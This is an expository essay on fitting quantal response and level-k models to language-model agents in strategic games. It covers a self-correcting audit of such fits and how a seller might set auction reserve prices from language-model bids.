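Most fits to language models come from matrix games, in which each player picks a row or column of a payoff table. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a truncated quantal response equilibrium with two parameters, τ and γ. τ is the average number of steps of strategic reasoning, and γ scales the precision, λ. An agent reasoning k steps has λ = γ × k, so an agent reasoning zero steps chooses at random.

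They tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, all at temperature 1. The 13 games included zero-sum contests, stag hunts (where cooperation pays only if both players choose it), prisoner's dilemmas and games with hidden information. Each model played each game 30 times, and they fitted τ and γ separately for each game.

The estimates of τ varied widely between games. In the basic zero-sum game, τ was 4.74 for o1, 1.54 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1. In a stag hunt with high payoffs, o1's estimate fell to 0.63 and DeepSeek-R1's rose to 4.23. If τ measured a fixed trait of a model, the order of these two models shouldn't reverse between games.

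The data also provide little support for many of these numbers. The appendix to the later conference version, *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, contains 208 estimates of γ for 16 models, and 79 of them are zero to three decimal places. If γ is zero, agents at every level choose at random, so any value of τ fits equally well. For GLM-4, γ was zero in 12 of the 13 games, yet the published τ for those games ranges from 0.17 to 1.49.

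Some of the published figures can't come from the same fit. For o1 in the basic prisoner's dilemma, the τ of 0.143 implies that 87% of choices are random, so no action could have a probability above about 57%, but the likelihood for the same game implies nearly perfect prediction. The study is good evidence that language models' choices vary across games, but I wouldn't use its precision estimates elsewhere.

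Ferraz and colleagues found better support for the basic idea. They ran four open models from 2024 and 2025 through all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. For each game they took the action that equilibrium theory prescribes and calculated how much more it paid than the alternative against an opponent choosing at random. As a quantal response model predicts, the two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 chose the prescribed action more often when it paid more, and chose at chance level when both actions paid the same. Their choices depended on the payoff difference about twice as strongly as people's.

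The fourth model, GPT-OSS, reasons before it answers, and it chose the prescribed action most of the time in every type of game. Its choices responded to payoffs about as strongly as people's did, so its higher success rate had to come from the intercept, a constant tendency towards the prescribed action. Its choices were also so consistent that a raw precision estimate would have been unreliable, so Ferraz and colleagues compared models by the average probability of their most likely action.

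They warn against reading these fits as descriptions of reasoning. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 made almost identical choices. However, after controlling for the actual payoff difference, the model's internal signal of that difference helped predict its choices only in the tuned version. Two agents can therefore share a fitted curve and still respond differently to a change the fit didn't cover.

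Newer models pose a different problem for quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that each player's mistakes are independent of the others'. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) propose a version that lets players' choices depend on one another, and test it on 201,600 one-shot decisions from six deployments of GPT-5.x models. Their version fitted play between AI agents better overall than the standard one did, but the standard version fitted better in games they constructed by combining human and AI choices independently.

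The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new version, which has a separate parameter for each action of each player and whose reported fit is measured on the same data used to estimate those parameters. Still, independence is a doubtful assumption when a seller's bidders all run on the same model. If all three underbid for the same reason, their errors don't average out, and the second-highest bid falls too.

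### An audit that withdrew its own findings

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) critically re-examined the most instructive fit, which was their own. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, they went back to the raw transcripts of 1,855 games that seven models had played for the paper's first version.

The main game, Strategic Claim, was a bluffing game. Two agents each receive a private number from 1 to 6 and claim that number or a higher one. Each also sets a threshold at which it challenges the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points, a successful challenge moves 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, and a false accusation moves 2 points from the challenger to the accused agent.

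Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn two claims from the first version of their paper. One was that bluffing converged to within 4% of the equilibrium rate. The other was that the models fell into three clusters: near equilibrium, well described by quantal response, and near random.

The convergence came largely from missing answers. The experiment allowed 1,024 tokens per response, and two reasoning models often used them all before answering. Kimi K2 Thinking returned nothing in 1,274 of 1,280 rounds, and GPT-5-mini returned nothing in 1,101. The software silently recorded each empty answer as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. These recorded claims lowered the overall bluffing rate towards the supposed equilibrium rate of 34%. When agents with a number of 3 or lower did answer, they bluffed 52% of the time in the last two rounds.

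The target was also wrong, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived it from payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played. In the equilibrium they computed for the actual game, agents with a number of 3 or lower bluff two-thirds of the time.

The three clusters came from an invalid comparison. The first version labelled each model with the theory that best fitted its choices, but the set of choices being predicted differed between models. Working backwards from the published scores gives an average of 2.9 to 5.9 possible actions, depending on the model, and predicting one of three actions is easier than predicting one of six. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun then scored every theory on the same event, whether an agent with a number of 3 or lower bluffed, four of the seven best-fit labels changed.

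They also compared the quantal response model with a non-strategic one that assumes a single fixed bluffing rate for each language model. They fitted both on 70% of the games and tested them on the rest. The last two columns of the table convert their scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each fitted model gave to the choices the agents actually made. A coin flip would score 0.50.

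| Model | Bluffing rate | Fitted λ, all claims | Fixed rate, new games | Quantal response, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

For each of the five language models with usable answers, the quantal response model predicted choices at best slightly better than a coin flip. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed only 11% of the time, yet the quantal response model gave its choices a probability of one half. The fitted λ on this decision was zero for almost every language model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5% of the time and its λ was again zero. In both games the agents' choices were far from random but didn't follow the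 payoffs that the quantal response model assumed.

Those assumed payoffs were faulty. For Strategic Claim, the λ estimates still use the first version's payoffs, which the game never used, and fixed guesses about how agents update their expectations of each other. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose this and treat λ only as a summary of fit. They also acknowledge that their data can't separate λ from sampling temperature.

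More games wouldn't have solved the problem. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated agents that followed the logit formula, they could recover a moderate λ accurately from as few as 18 games. GPT-4o-mini's λ of 1.11 across all possible claims has a narrow 95% interval, 0.93 to 1.31. But that interval is calculated by assuming the logit formula is right, so its narrowness isn't evidence that the formula describes GPT-4o-mini's choices.

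Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under all three descriptions of the game, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to between 65% and 67% when the prompt described the game in more formal or more minimal terms. The first version wrongly reported that bluffing vanished under those two descriptions, because a field was missing from the log.

### Setting a price from such a fit

The audit included a first-price auction, and a seller could easily repeat its errors. When the software couldn't read a bid, it entered half the agent's value, which is the equilibrium bid with two bidders and evenly spread values. It did this for 89% of Kimi K2's bids, so Kimi K2 looked like a perfect bidder even though it mostly failed to answer. For three other models, a second fallback sometimes recorded the first number in the agent's explanation as its bid. A seller should check logged bids against the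 raw responses before fitting anything, and count a failed response as no bid.

The second-price model has the same problem even when the log is clean. Suppose a seller fits λ to agents that mostly underbid. The model can only fit the shortfall as noise, which widens the bell curve on both sides and predicts many overbids that won't happen. It predicts that an agent whose value equals the reserve will clear it about half the time, but in practice the agent would clear it much less often. The seller would therefore expect too many sales near the reserve and could set it too high.

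A seller could instead take the gaps between value and bid from trial auctions and assume that new agents will show the same gaps, which is the equivalent of the audit's fixed bluffing rate. This needs no λ and keeps the lopsided errors and the two groups of bids. But it can't predict how bids would change under a different payment rule, and a model based on payoffs could be worth its extra assumptions if it can. GPT-4o's bids barely responded to the payment rule, however, so a seller should check that a fitted λ predicts bids in new auctions better than the logged gaps do before using it to set a reserve. No published study appears to have made that comparison for language-model bidders.

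## Does level-k reasoning describe their choices?

In a level-k model, an agent makes mistakes because it wrongly assumes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than it does, whereas quantal response treats mistakes as noise. If the level-k model described language-model agents, a seller could estimate how many steps they think ahead and use that number to predict their bids under untried rules.

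### Levels in a guessing game

The standard example is a contest in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. It picks at random, so its choices average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general,

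choice at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

In equilibrium everyone picks 0, which the levels approach but never reach.

A level-3 player makes the odd assumption that all the others stop after exactly two steps. The cognitive hierarchy model instead assumes that the number of steps varies across players according to a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and that each player best-responds to a mixture of all the players who take fewer steps, in their true relative proportions. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two. A two-step player therefore believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player picks 23.9, well above the 14.8 that a level-3 player picks.

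*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as ends of one scale. At one end, players believe everyone else is one step of reasoning behind them, and at the other they know the true proportion of players at each lower step.

### Why ordinary auctions hide the level

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) applied level-k reasoning to bidding as a possible explanation for the winner's curse and for overbidding in private-value auctions. In its model, a level-0 bidder either bids at random across the permitted range or bids its own value. As in the guessing game, each higher level best-responds to the level below it.

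Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction with private values, so a bidder at any level above 0 bids its value. Limited depth of reasoning therefore can't explain why GPT-4o and other older models underbid. Level-0 play doesn't explain it either, because a bidder that bids at random across the whole range would overbid about as often as it underbid, whereas more than 80% of GPT-4o's incorrect bids were too low.

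Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, considers another version of level 0, which bids at random between zero and its value. This would produce underbidding, but only because of the assumption about level 0. This version also fails in first-price auctions because it makes the higher levels bid well below equilibrium, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid above it.

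First-price auctions have a different problem, because level-k reasoning and equilibrium play can lead to the same bids. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, level-0 bids are evenly spread over that range, whether level 0 bids at random or bids its value. A level-1 agent with value v that bids b wins with probability b, so its expected profit is (v − b) × b, which is highest at b = v/2. A level-2 agent expects its rival to bid half its value. That doubles the chance of winning for every bid up to 1/2, so the best bid stays the same. The equilibrium bid is also v/2, so bids of half the value are consistent with any level above 0 and with equilibrium play.

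With three bidders, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, every level above 0 bids two-thirds of value. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect bids therefore don't show which of these levels it uses, and GPT-4o's average bid of 0.82 of its value doesn't match any of them.

Other distributions of values can separate the levels. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the chance that a rival's value is below v is √v, so low values are more common. With two bidders, the equilibrium bid is then v/3. A level-1 agent still bids v/2 if it expects random bids, but it bids v/3, as in equilibrium, if it expects its rival to bid its value. To infer a level from such bids, the seller also has to know how the agent expects a naive rival to bid.

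### The cancelled-bid auction

Rasooly looked for an auction that keeps evenly spread values, which are easy for participants to understand, but in which low-level reasoning and equilibrium still predict different bids. One solution was a first-price auction with random cancellation. Two bidders have values from 0 to 100, and the software cancels each bid with probability one half. A surviving bid wins if the rival's bid is lower or has been cancelled.

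A level-1 bidder should bid zero whatever its value. If its own bid isn't cancelled, even a bid of zero wins half the time, because the rival's bid is cancelled half the time. Raising the bid by 1 adds just under half a percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth less than 0.5, but it adds at least 0.5 to the expected payment. A level-2 bidder then bids 1 to beat the zeros, and a level-3 bidder bids 2, except at the lowest values. Equilibrium bids are much higher, rising to about 25 at the top value and averaging about 20% of the average value.

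The 84 participants, all Oxford students, bid about 46% of the average value. Equilibrium and level-k both predicted bids that were too low, but level-k was much further off. Even when Rasooly let each observation take whichever level from 1 to 3 fitted it best, level-k's root-mean-square error was 21.3, compared with 15.1 for equilibrium. Without the cap on levels, the estimated levels were typically between 30 and 35, far more steps of reasoning than anyone plausibly takes.

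Other checks also went against the level-k model. When participants could bid only in multiples of 5, it predicted that bids would rise about fivefold, but the average stayed at 46%. Participants' levels in the auction did not correlate with their levels in a simpler game known to prompt this kind of reasoning. When asked to explain their bids, only two participants mentioned reasoning about what the opponent would do.

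Rasooly suggests that auctions offer no obvious naive starting point and that the best reply is hard to work out. That difficulty may matter less for a language model that can do the algebra, but the lack of a starting point applies to any bidder. None of the language-model studies discussed here used the cancelled-bid auction, though a seller could easily run it as a trial. At high values, it would separate low-level bids from equilibrium bids. Telling level 1 from level 2 would be harder, because their bids differ by only 1, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's second-price bids were off by about $2 on average.

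### Estimates for language models

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted both models to six language models from 2023 to 2025, three of them trained to reason before answering. They collected 100 independent responses, or sequences of responses, in each condition.

One game was the contest described above, with 11 players and different multipliers. Another was a two-person guessing game in which each player aims for a multiple of the other's number, and the players' multipliers and permitted ranges can differ. In the third, the 11–20 game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking exactly one less than the other. Level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, and so on. The estimates of τ were:

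| Model | Contest, 2/3 | Contest, 1/2 | Contest, 4/3 | Two-person guessing | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
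| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Human participants | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that the reasoning models think more steps ahead than the other models and often match or exceed people. The strongest evidence for this comes from the two-person guessing game. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't reliably work out a best reply even when told the opponent's number, so Kader and Lee left them out.

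The fitted reasoning levels show the same general pattern. In the standard contest, o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest shares of high-level answers. In the 11–20 game, people mostly played at levels 2 and 3, and among the models only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came close.

But τ doesn't look like a stable property of a model. When the multiplier is 4/3, the same reasoning leads up towards 100 instead of down towards 0. All six models passed the comprehension questions for this version, yet five had an estimated τ of zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly learned from texts in which the numbers go down. Jia and colleagues' estimates for matrix games were similarly unstable, with the models' ranking changing from one game to the next.

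Some individual estimates are also weak. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate of 4.00 in the standard contest has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 4.23, so it is compatible with no strategic reasoning. In a two-player version, o1-preview's τ rose to 7.09, but the lower number always wins that version, so choosing 0 is safe and requires no reasoning about the other player.

How o1-preview compares with humans depends heavily on which people were tested. The human estimate was 0.00 for one group in the standard contest and 3.01 for another group that wasn't told how many people were playing. An auction seller couldn't safely conclude from these figures that o1-preview would outthink human bidders.

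### Do agents change level between rounds?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, argues that agents don't start to reason further after seeing a few results. If they did, a fitted level would be less useful. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a one-shot guessing contest and a ten-round public goods game. In the public goods game, each of four players received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one cost the giver a net 0.6.

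In the data used for comparison, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures tested. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a contribution level associated with the type of game and then keep to it.

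The contributions look static, but they don't identify a player's level of reasoning. Contributing nothing is best for a player who wants only tokens, whatever the others do, so every level above 0 should contribute nothing. The second-price auction has the same problem. Steady contributions could just as well come from a habit of cooperating.

Teo also infers depth of reasoning from how much more an agent contributes when it is told to expect a higher average contribution from the others. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the largest model 0.47 to 0.70, depending on temperature. Teo considers this stronger evidence of deeper reasoning in larger models than the guessing contest provides. But giving more when others give more isn't a best reply for a player who wants only tokens, so the larger models may instead be more willing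 to reciprocate.

The guessing contest is better suited to revealing a level, but it had only one round, so it can't show whether the level changes. Guesses fell as models got larger only after Teo set aside two of the six sizes, and the remaining four would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. One of the two models set aside, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from a random guess of 50, but an agent that started from 100 could have reached it in two steps by taking two-thirds each time. The other, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.91 when compressed to four bits and 44.51 at eight bits, so a change in how a provider runs a model could change its apparent level.

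Kader and Lee's agents did change their guesses over ten rounds of the contest, when told the average after each one. With the 2/3 multiplier, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash got close to 0 by the last round. The agents may have reasoned more deeply with experience, but a fixed level of reasoning could also produce this decline. If every agent starts at 33.3 and then reasons one step from the previous average, picking two-thirds of it, their guesses will be below 1 by round ten. In auctions where bids depend on beliefs about rivals, a seller might therefore have to keep track of which past results the agents have seen, even if their level of reasoning never changes.

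### Games that reveal the level

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, note that an action identifies a player's level only if each level in the range of interest leads to a different action. They point out that a simple division game does not meet this condition. If level 0 claims some of the items, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims the same items as level 0.

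They built four games that meet the condition. One is an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids whether or not they win. Bids run from 0 to 10, and the prize is worth 12. A level-0 bidder bids 0, a level-1 bidder bids 1, and so on up to level 10.

An agent could get through such a sequence by adding 1 each time, without working out any best replies. Their Ring 11–20 game guards against this. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player receives its number, plus 10 if it asks for exactly 3 less than its left neighbour, or plus 3 if it asks for exactly 7 more than its right neighbour. From level 0 upwards, the best requests are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. An agent that keeps subtracting 3 would ask for 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

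When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%. Its individual best replies were usually correct, and most of its errors came from stopping one level short.

The more relevant test for an auction seller showed the agents 30 of the opponent's past actions instead of a description. Accuracy in the all-pay auction fell to between 10% and 18%, although 78% to 90% of bids were within one level of the target. Some of these misses may have been good bids, because Zhang and Sarkar added noise to the opponent's actions but counted only the best reply to its most common bid as correct. Against a level-5 opponent, that reply is 6, but their payoffs and noise formula imply that a bid of 7 earns about 3.9 on average and a bid of 6 only about 3.0.

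These experiments show that recent models can carry out many steps of such reasoning when told how many to take. A seller would need to know how many steps the models take by default, which the experiments don't show.

### What a fitted level could help to set

Knowing an agent's level could be useful in a first-price auction, where the best bid depends on what rivals will do. Some differences between agents can appear only when there is a reserve. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the seller has no use for the item. The textbook reserve is $50. In equilibrium, an agent with a value of $80 then bids about $55.60. A level-1 agent with the same value would bid half of it, $40, without a reserve, so it bids exactly $50 with one.

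Level-1 agents never bid more than the reserve once it is $50 or higher, so the reserve works like a fixed price. If R is the reserve in dollars,

expected revenue = R × (1 − (R/100)²)

which is highest at about $58. That reserve brings in about $38.50 on average, compared with $37.50 at the textbook $50. The answer is practically the same for level 2, whose agents bid one cent above the reserve. The seller therefore needs to know whether its bidders are at a low level or in equilibrium, but not which low level they are at. If they turn out to be equilibrium bidders, the $58 reserve loses about $0.71 compared with the textbook one.

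This could only work for agents whose bids without a reserve fit the model. GPT-5-mini's bids have fit so far, so trial auctions with a reserve could show whether it bids like a low-level or an equilibrium bidder. GPT-4o's bids don't fit, because they are too high even without a reserve.

In common-value auctions, a level-1 agent expects the others to bid at random, so it doesn't treat winning as a sign that its estimate was too high and makes no allowance for the winner's curse. If language-model bidders reasoned this way, a fitted level could help the seller set a reserve, or decide how many bidders to admit and how much information to publish about the item. But Rasooly cites evidence that, in people, the level-k model may predict the winner's curse for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o's losses don't establish its level either, since an agent can overpay simply by treating its estimate as accurate.

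A fitted level can't help set the reserve in a second-price or ascending auction with private values, because bidders at every level above 0 bid truthfully there. It is also irrelevant to a scoring rule that pays a single reporter according to the outcome, or to a fine that depends only on the seller's own disclosure, because in both cases the agent has no other player's reasoning to anticipate.

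## How is a reserve price set from language-model bids?

In a second-price auction, a seller can choose a reserve from the distribution of agents' bids, without knowing why the agents bid as they do, provided that the bids stay the same when the reserve changes.

### The formula for truthful bidders

Suppose that every bidder bids its value and the seller has no use for the item. Raising the reserve from r to r + d, where d is very small, has two effects. If exactly one bidder's value is above the reserve, that bidder pays d more. If the highest value lies between r and r + d, the seller loses a sale that would have brought in r.

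Let F(r) be the probability that a bidder's value is below r, and f(r) the density there, so that f(r) × d is the probability that the value falls in the small interval. With n bidders whose values are independent,

expected gain = n × F(r)^(n−1) × (1 − F(r)) × d

expected loss = n × F(r)^(n−1) × f(r) × d × r

At the best reserve the two are equal, and most of the terms cancel:

r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r)

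If the seller values the item at v₀, a lost sale costs it only r − v₀, which adds v₀ to the right-hand side. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, credit the formula to Riley and Samuelson and to Myerson, who published it separately in 1981. The number of bidders also cancels, so it doesn't affect the reserve. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, F(r) = r and f(r) = 1, so the textbook reserve is 0.5.

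### Putting bids in place of values

The derivation uses values only because truthful bidders bid them. If the agents' bids follow some other distribution G, with density g, and don't react to the reserve, the same steps give

r = (1 − G(r)) ÷ g(r)

The seller can estimate G from a log of bids alone. It needs the bidders' values only to compare the result with the textbook reserve or to predict how bids would change.

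If every agent bids a constant share *a* of its value and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the best reserve is *a* times the textbook reserve. A seller who values the item at v₀ > 0 should lower its reserve by less. With v₀ = 0.2 and *a* = 0.8, the best reserve falls from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas multiplying by *a* would give 0.48.

As an illustration, take two agents with values evenly spread between 0 and 1. If both bid truthfully, expected revenue is

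R(r) = 2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

The first term covers auctions in which only one bid clears the reserve and the winner pays r. The second covers auctions in which both bids clear it and the winner pays the lower one. A bid factor of a shrinks every bid in proportion, so revenue becomes a × R(r ÷ a) for any reserve up to a:

| Reserve | Revenue, truthful bids | Revenue, bids of 0.8 × value |
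|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.319 |

The tuned reserve of 0.4 earns 4.6% more than the textbook 0.5 against the agents that underbid, but most of the benefit comes from having a sensible reserve rather than from tuning it.

The gain from tuning shrinks quickly as bids approach values. GPT-4o bid 0.88 of its value on average in second-price auctions, and at that bid factor the gain is 1.2%. With three bidders, as in those experiments, the gain falls to 0.8% because the second-highest bid more often sets the price. A seller unsure of the bid factor should lean towards the lower reserve, because a reserve of 0.4 against truthful bidders loses 2.1% of the best possible revenue, while a reserve of 0.5 against agents with a bid factor of 0.8 loses 4.4%.

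### When the average bid misleads

Using a single bid factor can also give the wrong reserve. Suppose each agent has a 70% chance of bidding its value and a 30% chance of bidding 0.4 times its value, which roughly imitates GPT-4o's two groups of bids. The average bid factor is 0.82, which would give a reserve of 0.41.

With two bidders, that reserve of 0.41 earns 0.302 and the textbook 0.5 earns 0.309, so tuning to the average makes the seller 2.2% worse off. The formula with G has two solutions here, about 0.345 and 0.5, and each earns more than any reserve close to it. The lower one would keep many sales to the agents that underbid, while the higher one would give up most of those sales to charge the truthful agents more. A reserve of 0.41 loses sales that 0.345 would keep and charges the truthful agents less than 0.5 would.

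The safer method is to skip the bid factor and replay the logged auctions. For each candidate reserve, the seller adds up what it would have earned across those auctions, then picks the reserve with the highest total. This works for any bid distribution, but the seller should test the chosen reserve on auctions it didn't use to choose it.

### An advertising auction with GPT-4o-mini bidders

*Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) applied this method to language-model bids and comes closer than any other study here to running the whole tuning cycle. In the simulation, an AI assistant answers questions about outdoor gear and sells one sponsored slot in each answer. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, bid on behalf of two brands, one premium and one cheaper. Each agent read a brand profile, the conversation and a shared signal of current demand.

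With 600 conversations and 20 demand scenarios for each, this produced 12,000 auctions. Sheng and Guo chose the reserve on 60% of the conversations and measured revenue on another 30%. The best constant reserve was 32 cents. They then compared it with other pricing rules on the same bids:

| Pricing rule | Average revenue (cents) |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 28.39 |
| Second-price auction, reserves set per conversation | 32.98 |
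| Optimal auction if bids were independent | 34.66 |
| Second-price auction, constant reserve of 32 cents | 35.62 |
| Highest bidder wins, reserve depends on the rival's bid | 35.67 |
| Neural network trained on bids alone | 37.43 |
| Full pricing based on correlation between bids | 37.84 |

The tuned reserve raised revenue by 25% over no reserve, but that figure doesn't isolate the gain from allowing for underbidding. In the two-agent illustration, the tuned reserve also adds 25% over no reserve, and only a small part of that comes from using 0.4 instead of 0.5. Sheng and Guo treat each bid as the agent's value, so they have no separate values from which to calculate a textbook reserve.

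The best rule in the table earned 6.2% more than the constant reserve by using one brand's bid to judge what the other might pay. In one example, a brand typically bids 45 cents and its rival 35. If the rival bids 61, demand is probably strong, and the estimate for the first brand rises to about 65 cents, so the seller can ask that brand for more. The full rule also uses these estimates to decide who wins, and it remains strategy-proof even if the estimates are wrong. Giving the slot to the highest bidder and only adjusting the reserve earned barely more than the constant reserve.

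Reserves tailored to each conversation did 7.4% worse than the constant one. The network that set them predicted the average bids for new conversations hardly better than a constant guess, so the tailoring mostly added noise. When Sheng and Guo built a market in which the conversation did reveal one bidder's value, tailored reserves earned 103.9 cents, compared with 71.3 for the best constant reserve. They drew the values in that market from a formula instead of asking agents to bid.

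Foster and Ødegaard got better results from text in used-vehicle auctions, where the listing describes the item itself. They fine-tuned a language model to set reserves from listings and past bids. Using data from past auctions with human bidders rather than a live trial, they estimated that these reserves would raise revenue by 14.6% over the existing ones.

The 32-cent reserve does not transfer well to other settings. On 580 real search queries, with the same bidding procedure, the best constant reserve was 25 cents, and telling the agents to calculate their bids lowered it to 10 cents. Sheng and Guo also chose a reserve from auctions with moderate demand and applied it to auctions with unusually weak or strong demand. Their reported margins imply that this reserve earned about 5% less than the best constant reserve for those auctions.

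Sheng and Guo recorded behaviour, chose a parameter and tested it on new conversations. They collected the bids once and applied every pricing rule to that same set, so they did not fit a model of how bids respond to the reserve.

### Agents that see the reserve before they bid

A reserve shouldn't change truthful bids in a second-price auction, but agents that underbid have a reason to react to one. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.55 plans to bid 0.44 and learns that the reserve is 0.5. Its planned bid would certainly lose, but a bid of 0.5 could win at a profit.

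If both agents in the illustration reason this way, each bids 0.8 of its value or the reserve, whichever is higher, and stays out if its value is below the reserve. The tuned reserve of 0.4 then earns 0.369, the textbook reserve of 0.5 earns 0.389, and the best reserve is about 0.55. The same log of bids is therefore consistent with a best reserve below or above the textbook one, depending on how the agents react to the reserve, which can't be learned from the log.

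The reserve may also act as an anchor, a number that pulls a judgement towards it even though it is irrelevant. Suppose each agent would bid 0.8 of its value but moves that bid a fifth of the way towards the reserve. The same bids clear the reserve as before, but winners pay a little less, and the best reserve rises from 0.40 to 0.42. A seller that ignored this kind of anchoring would lose only about 0.1% of revenue.

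The laboratory auctions don't show which reaction to expect, because the standard second-price prompt that Zhu and colleagues used doesn't mention a reserve. A seller could find out by assigning values to trial agents, announcing different reserves and checking how agents bid when their value is above the reserve but their usual bid would be below it. If those agents raise their bids, the seller shouldn't cut the reserve in proportion to the bid factor.

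The seller could instead keep the reserve secret until the bids are in. The agents then can't react to it, so the calculation from G holds. But the seller gives up any higher bids that an announced reserve might have prompted. In the illustration, the seller earns at most 0.333 with a secret reserve, and up to 0.392 with an announced one if agents raise their bids to meet it.

### First-price auctions

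Replaying old bids doesn't work for setting a reserve in a first-price auction. The winner pays its own bid whatever the reserve is, so when bids are held fixed, a reserve can only prevent sales, and having no reserve will always look best. Feng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* that the seller gains if and only if the reserve leads bidders to bid more.

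*Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case from Yahoo's advertising exchange. One bidder values an advertising slot at $3 and bids $2, because its rival values the slot at only $1. If the exchange sets a reserve of $2.50, the $2 bid can't win, so the bidder does better to raise it to $2.50 and earn $0.50. The exchange then earns $0.50 more.

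To choose a first-price reserve, the seller therefore needs a response function b(r, v), giving the bid of an agent with value v when the reserve is r. In Feng and colleagues' perfect response model, a bidder keeps its old bid if that meets the reserve, raises it to the reserve if its value is high enough, and otherwise drops out. Other responses fit a log of auctions without a reserve equally well.

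Consider three agents with values evenly spread between 0 and 1 that bid 0.82 of their value when there is no reserve, as GPT-4o did on average. They bring in 0.615. Three response models predict very different results from a reserve of 0.5:

| How agents respond | Revenue at a reserve of 0.5 | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it and bid 0.82 × v | 0.530 | None |
| They raise a bid only as far as the reserve requires | 0.581 | None |
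| They bid r + 0.82 × (v − r) | 0.655 | About 0.38 |

In the third model, agents shade only the part of their value above the reserve, so even agents whose bids would have cleared the reserve anyway bid more. A behavioural model is useful here if it can predict which of these rows is right. For example, a level-1 agent would respond as in the second row, while an equilibrium bidder would raise its bids by more. Nobody has published language-model agents' bids at several reserves, which are needed to decide between the models.

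Theory gives less help in setting reserves for first-price auctions than for second-price auctions. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a 2020 survey, notes that the best first-price reserve is much harder to find, even with two bidders whose values follow the same distribution. For some distributions, the seller earns more by giving the two bidders different reserves.

Yahoo's advertising exchange uses data to estimate how the distribution of each bidder's bids depends on the reserve, then picks the reserve with the highest expected revenue. Alcobendas and colleagues put the annual gain at 1.3% for display advertising and 2.5% for video. Staff had previously set reserves by hand, without accounting for how bidders would change their bids.

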